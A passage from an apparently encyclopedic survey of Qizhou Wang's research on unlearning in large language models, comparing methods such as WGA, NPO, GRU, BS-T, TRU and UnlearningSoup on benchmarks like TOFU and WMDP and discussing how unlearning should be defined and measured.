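Gradient ascent (GA) destroyed the model even with the retention term. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) beat negative preference optimization (NPO) on both removal and retention, so the two can be ranked without calibration. Token-wise NPO removed slightly more of the targeted knowledge than WGA but retained much less of the rest.

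Yüce and colleagues later retested WGA with newer models and a language model as judge. They scored each method by its smallest percentage reduction in targeted knowledge across several rewordings, minus the percentage loss on retained questions. With 10% of TOFU targeted, WGA scored 62.1 and NPO 43.0. On RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, WGA scored 51.9 and NPO 8.5. Their own method, ATWU, surpassed WGA with 91.7 on TOFU and 58.7 on RWKU. RMU, which did badly in Wang's tests, scored 85.9 on TOFU after more thorough tuning.

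The retest also supports the comparison with early stopping. WGA's gain seems to come from the brake rather than from picking out the tokens that carry the secret, such as "Karachi" in the example. Its weights identified such tokens less well than chance. On a smaller model, plain GA with perfect labels for those tokens scored 39.5, slightly below the 41.5 that WGA scored without labels.

### What counts as unlearning

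In the gradient paper, Wang and colleagues pursue what they call full removal, erasing as much of the targeted knowledge as possible. The classical goal is to make the model behave as if it had never trained on the targeted data. The two goals differ because a model can often guess answers it never trained on. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on TOFU without the targeted 5%, and it still predicted 61% of the tokens in the targeted answers when given the correct preceding tokens. Under the classical goal, an unlearned model should guess equally well, whereas full removal would push its accuracy lower.

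TOFU's own measure, forget quality, follows the classical goal. For each question, researchers compute a truth ratio, which compares the model's probability for the correct answer with its probabilities for wrong ones. A statistical test then compares the ratios of the unlearned model with those of a model that never saw the targeted authors. Forget quality is the *p*-value, which is high when the test cannot tell the two apart. A separate score, model utility, combines several measures of how well the model still answers other questions. (The main text of the gradient paper swaps the two descriptions.)

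When 5% of the data was targeted for unlearning on Llama-2-7B, forget quality was −10.0 for NPO and −16.3 for WGA, on a log scale where values nearer zero are better. Token-wise NPO scored −32.1, the same as before unlearning. Wang and colleagues call NPO's lead an abnormal case and still prefer their own methods, because NPO had lost most of its retention. But in their results NPO also led at 10% on the same model, with −12.2 against −24.9. WGA led in the other four combinations of model and data, so their claim that the two goals usually agree is only partly right. NPO's lead means little in practice, because even −10.0 corresponds to a *p*-value below 0.0001. The test easily distinguished every method's model from one that had never seen the data. More recent methods come closer to matching such a model. In *TULIP*, Kim and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.72 (not on a log scale) at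 10% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.00 for NPO.

Changing the goal can reverse how methods rank. GD did very well under UWC but came last of eight methods in the benchmark by Dorna and colleagues, with an overall score of 0.009. It removed more than any other method, but it removed so much that the model was easy to distinguish from one that had never seen the data, which ruined its privacy score.

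In *Position*, an ICML paper, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that only the classical goal should be called "machine unlearning". They class GA and NPO as output suppression because neither method guarantees a match with a retrained model. Their best argument concerns a company that trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning without permission and must then make the model unlearn it. If the model no longer reproduced those solutions, it would pass most current tests, even if it kept the general ability it gained from them. ES would not detect this ability either, because it checks only particular answers.

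The usual reply is that retraining a large model for comparison costs too much. Wang and colleagues excluded metrics that need a retrained model from the evaluation paper because they are difficult to compute, and acknowledged that how to measure influence without one is unsolved. Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining is often infeasible, but say that researchers should then name a substitute for comparison or claim only that the model no longer discloses the material. They would also accept "unlearning" as a broad term if authors added qualifiers and tested their claims.

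Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. On TOFU the two are largely the same, because the targeted set contains all the training questions about each targeted author. The distinction matters for real requests. If a woman's home address appears on two web pages and the company retrains without one of them, the model may still be able to produce the address from the other. The retraining would satisfy the classical definition for the deleted page, but she would probably want the address removed completely.

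## Later unlearning methods and wider work, 2025–2026

Since the two ICLR papers of 2025, other people have led most of the unlearning research that Wang has co-authored. Wang's home page lists six papers dated 2026. Wang is first author of none and second author of four, often with an early-career researcher.

The page also lists people Wang has mentored. Yue Wang, an undergraduate at University College London, led the GRU paper and began a doctorate in Melbourne in 2026. Puning Yang and Junfeng Liao were master's students in China who went on to doctorates at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Haotian Zheng, who led the earlier ATOL paper on OOD detection, left for the University of Hong Kong in 2024. Kemou Li of the University of Macau, another recent first author, is not on the list.

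### GRU: correcting the direction

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) changes how strongly each token counts in an unlearning step. Yue Wang, Qizhou Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, change the direction of the step. Their method, gradient rectified unlearning, works on top of GA, NPO, WGA or any other method that follows a gradient. At each step it computes the unlearning gradient *g*ᵤ and the gradient *g*ᵣ of the ordinary loss on non-targeted data. The dot product of the two is the G-effect on non-targeted data. If it is zero or more, GRU leaves the step alone. If it is negative, GRU subtracts the part of *g*ᵤ that conflicts with retention:

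*g*ᵤ − (*g*ᵤ · *g*ᵣ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ.

In the toy model with two weights, *g*ᵤ was (−3, −4) for GA and *g*ᵣ was (3, 0). Their dot product is −9 and ‖*g*ᵣ‖² is 9, so GRU adds (3, 0) to *g*ᵤ and gets (0, −4). The targeted G-effect changes from −25 to −16 and the non-targeted one from −9 to 0. This makes removal slower, and it slows further as the two gradients come closer to pointing in opposite directions. If they are exactly opposite, the step becomes zero and the method has to try another batch of targeted data.

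Researchers in continual learning, where a model learns one task after another, have used similar projections since 2017 to protect old tasks from new ones. For unlearning, the protection holds only for small steps and only for data that *g*ᵣ represents. A single small batch gives a noisy *g*ᵣ, so GRU keeps a running average of it and caps the length of each step.

On TOFU, Yue Wang and colleagues added GRU to five methods and report better forget quality and model utility in every case. For GA on Llama-2-7B, with 5% of the data targeted for removal, forget quality rose from −16.9 to −3.5. This is a large gain, but the model would still be distinguishable, by the statistical test behind the score, from one never trained on that data. On Llama-2-7B, GRU worked best with GA and WGA at 5% and with NPO at 10%. The stated aim was to break the trade-off between removal and retention, but the appendix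 reports cases on two other benchmarks, WMDP and MUSE, where retention improved but removal was somewhat weaker.

GRU also needs non-targeted data that represent everything the model should retain. In TOFU these data mostly describe other invented authors, and Yue Wang and colleagues acknowledge the bias. For cases with no such data, they propose a variant that protects each targeted item's neighbours in the targeted set. For each item, it fine-tunes the model on that item, records the change in the weights, and corrects the change so that reversing it does not harm the other items. It then subtracts the average corrected change from the original weights. On Llama-2-7B in the 10% setting, the variant reduced model utility from 0.63 to 0.47, compared with 0.29 for NPO and 0.12 for WGA, and it had the best forget quality of the methods tested without non-targeted data.

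Wang was second author of two other unlearning papers at ICML 2025. Puning Yang led one on criteria for reweighting the loss. Its method, SatImp, is a weighted form of GA, like NPO and WGA. Abudukelimu Wuerkaixi led the other, on continual unlearning, where removal requests arrive one after another. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that later changes in such a sequence can restore what earlier ones removed or degrade the rest of the model.

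### LLM Beliefs: where the probability goes

GRU protects unrelated answers but does not control what the model writes in place of the targeted one. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, a question about which language an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, typically writes in. The original answer is that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning with NPO, a small Llama model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The model's probability for the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and the overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) from 1.00 to 0.20, so both scores indicated that the unlearning had worked, even though the reply still contained the fact.

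Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the targeted answer loses goes to other answers. Close substitutes gain most because a GA step raises the logit of each non-targeted word in proportion to that word's current probability. Suppose that at one point in the answer the model gives "typically" a probability of 0.6, "mainly" 0.2, "usually" 0.1 and all other words 0.1 together. A GA step lowers the logit of "typically" in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. It raises the logit of "mainly" in proportion to 0.2 and that of "usually" in proportion to 0.1.

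To check this on whole answers, Li and colleagues sampled alternative answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A language model judged the most likely ones to be closest in meaning to the original answers. Both GA and NPO made these likely alternatives more probable at first. GA later damaged the model so badly that the effect faded, but the effect lasted under NPO. The NPO model's answers also stayed much closer in meaning to the original answers than those of a model retrained without the data.

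Their remedy, BS-T (the BS is for "bootstrapping"), spreads the unlearning over the likely substitutes. At each position it takes the model's *k* likeliest tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, which gives a distribution *q*. It then minimises

Σᵥ *t*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ, with *t* = (1 − λ) · (targeted token) + λ*q*,

where *v* runs over tokens and λ sets how much the substitutes count. At λ = 0 this is plain GA. With *k* = 3 and λ = 0.5 in the example, the push on "mainly" drops from 0.2 to 0.09. It is still upward, and reversing it would take a λ above 0.9, the combined probability of the three words. The tokens of a real network share weights, so this arithmetic does not settle what happens in practice. Li and colleagues measured a steady fall in probability for both the targeted answers and their likely substitutes. A more expensive version, BS-S, has the model write whole answers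 to the targeted questions and adds those to the targeted data.

The table gives results for TOFU on Llama-3.1-8B and for WMDP on Zephyr-7B. The TOFU score combines removal, including extraction strength (ES), with retention and fluency; higher scores are better. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 0.25. MMLU measures retention by testing general knowledge.

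| Method | TOFU, 5% | TOFU, 10% | WMDP biology (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| WGA | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| BS-T | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| BS-S | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

BS-T clearly outperforms NPO at 5% but has no advantage at 10%, and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, NPO is slightly ahead even at 5%. BS-S is more consistent. The evidence for both methods is stronger on WMDP, where they remove as much as NPO and keep much more general knowledge, though RMU keeps about as much as BS-S.

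In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) treat the squeezing effect as a mathematical limit on every method that works through next-token probabilities. This is too strong, because probability removed from the original answer must move to other outputs, but it doesn't have to move to paraphrases. A retrained model's probabilities also add up to one, and its answers resembled the originals much less than NPO's did.

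### Training the model to explain a refusal

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, specify the replacement answer directly. For each targeted question, they use a DeepSeek reasoning model to generate an explanation of why the request falls within the material to be removed, followed by a polite refusal that offers something else. They then train the model undergoing unlearning on both texts. If asked for the woman's home address, such a model would generate an explanation that the request is for a private person's details, then decline and perhaps suggest contacting her through a public channel.

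Refusing does not erase anything, so their method, targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), adds a gradient difference (GD) term that makes the original answers less likely. (The GRU variant for missing data, also abbreviated TRU, is a different method.) The reasoning is meant to teach the model what to refuse, so that it also refuses rewordings and translations while still answering unrelated questions. When Liao and colleagues widened the scope on TOFU from the chosen authors to personal information in general, the model began refusing questions that only hinted at such information.

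A DeepSeek model also does the scoring, from 0 to 10. For targeted questions it rates relevance, rejection and helpfulness, which together make up "unlearning quality". For other questions it rates readability, specificity and logic, which make up "retention quality". The averages for WMDP's biology questions are:

| Method | Unlearning quality | Retention quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.4 | 4.2 |
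| NPO | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| WGA | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| RMU | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| TRU | 7.0 | 4.2 |

TRU's lead on unlearning quality is very large, but the measure rewards the behaviour that TRU trains. A model that has lost the knowledge and outputs gibberish scores near zero, as does the original model, which still has all of it. The retention average also hides that TRU's answers were more readable than the original model's (7.1 against 5.5) but less specific (2.6 against 3.5) and less logical (2.9 against 3.6). RMU beat the original model on all three, so the judge's scores reflect more than retention.

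The ablations are more persuasive. With refusals but no reasoning, unlearning quality rose to about 9 and retention quality fell below 3, because the model refused too much. So the reasoning seems to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart. TRU also held up under attack. Translating the questions into Spanish or Russian lowered unlearning quality by less than half a point, and retraining on 15 targeted samples lowered it from 7.0 to 6.6. These tests show that the refusals are stable, but they are weaker evidence that the knowledge has gone, which Yoon and colleagues would want to know before calling the method unlearning.

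One of Liao and colleagues' motivating examples does not support their point. They write that a model unlearned with NPO reveals its biology knowledge when asked in Spanish, but the answer they print is an invented story about a surgery patient.

*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), an ICML paper with Puning Yang as first author, also aims to combine erasing knowledge with refusing to answer. In April 2026 Wang announced two unlearning papers at that conference and congratulated "Puning and He", without giving the other paper's title.

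### UnlearningSoup: mixing instead of retuning

All these methods require choosing settings. For GRU alone, Yue Wang and colleagues list 12 candidate values for the running average and 7 for the cap on step length. In UnlearningSoup, Yang and colleagues report that the methods are so sensitive to their settings that finding a good combination can take seven training runs. The best settings for one model or dataset often fail on another, which can mean six more runs.

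The training loss is little help in the search. It moves steadily in one direction while the balance of removal and retention first improves and then gets worse. Yang and colleagues therefore judge each model by a deviation score,

100 × √(ES on targeted data² + (1 − ES on non-targeted data)²),

where lower is better. The gradient paper's 10% results on Llama-2-7B give WGA a score of 34 and NPO 88. The model before unlearning scores 85, slightly better than NPO.

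Yang and colleagues found that averaging the weights of separately trained models often gives a better score than any of the models alone. Their EfficientSoup trains only two unlearned models, which by default differ only in their random seed. It mixes the better one with the original model, searching for the best proportion by repeatedly narrowing the range, then mixes the result with the other unlearned model in the same way. Wang's evaluation procedure, UWC, uses the same kind of model mixing, but EfficientSoup keeps the mixture as the final model. A companion method, PerformanceSoup, combines the candidate models people already have from tuning, giving better ones more weight and dropping any that make the mixture worse.

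Mixing saves time because testing is much faster than training. For WGA on the smallest Llama, one training run took about 11 minutes and one ES check took 3 seconds. The reported efficiency gain of 2.4 to 3.3 times comes mainly from training two models instead of six or seven, so anyone who would have stopped after three runs would save much less. EfficientSoup also improved quality on TOFU, raising the main statistical score of all seven methods on all six models, though for WGA the gain ranged from 11% down to 1%. Because it relies on ES as its guide on TOFU, it shares the weakness that Yüce and colleagues found in ES, which is that one wrong word near the end of an answer can hide a leak.

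For WGA and the other tuned methods, the finding means that a published score describes a method at a well-chosen setting on a particular model, and is a poor guide to how the method will do elsewhere without more tuning. WGA's own results vary a great deal. On Llama-3.1-8B with 10% of TOFU targeted, NPO beat WGA by 0.63 to 0.52 in Li and colleagues' tests, while WGA beat NPO by 7.1 to 6.6 in Yang and colleagues' tests. On WMDP, Li and colleagues found that WGA lowered Zephyr-7B's general-knowledge score by ten points, and Liao and colleagues found that it left the same model unable to give a usable answer. The scores measure different things, so tuning is probably not the whole explanation. Still, small differences between tuned methods should be given little weight, and any comparison should include the effort of finding the settings.

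Tuning did not fix WGA's prose either. On Llama-3.1-8B, the tuned WGA model scored 0.7 for the quality of its replies to targeted questions, compared with 6.1 before unlearning and 7.3 for BS-T. Mixing raised WGA's score only to 2.2.

### Preference optimisation, fine-tuning and memory

Wang's newer papers apply some of the same ideas outside unlearning. *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, a 2025 preprint led by Yue Wang with Niu, Han and Sugiyama among the co-authors, studies how training on preferred and rejected answers affects a model. This is close to Qizhou Wang's earlier work, because NPO is the half of that training that uses rejected answers.

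Two papers from 2026 use forgetting to help a model learn. Ali Taheri led *Forgetting: A New Mechanism Towards Better Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Liang Chen led *EEPO*, an ICLR paper on "sample-then-forget", a way to make a model explore more widely during training. Xu and colleagues call this kind of forgetting "functional forgetting" and distinguish it from unlearning, since helping a model learn better does not in itself fulfil a removal request.

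*Belief Memory*, a 2026 preprint led by Junfeng Liao, is about memory for AI agents that can observe only part of their situation. Such memory also makes information harder to remove. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent may keep information in stored conversations, search indexes and caches, so deleting it from the model's weights may not remove it from the system. Even if a company removed the home address completely from the model's weights, its assistant could still retrieve it from stored notes.

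### Talks and outside views

Wang's home page lists two technical talks: one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2025 on methods, evaluation and broader applications of LLM unlearning, and the AAAI tutorial on OOD detection. On policy, the GRU paper's impact statement calls for more research into "legally sound and reliable LLMs" that respect individual rights and intellectual property.

Liao and colleagues divide attempts to improve GA into four groups, and Wang has worked on two of them. WGA and SatImp reweight the loss, while GRU and the continual method constrain the direction of updates. Methods in the other two groups either add a retention term, as GD does, or disturb the model's internal representations, as RMU does.

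Xu and colleagues, who are not in Wang's group, similarly place GRU among methods that correct gradients to balance removal and retention. They group the continual method with others that restrict or filter each update. They also cite SatImp and *Distinguishable Deletion*, but neither of the two unlearning papers that Wang led.
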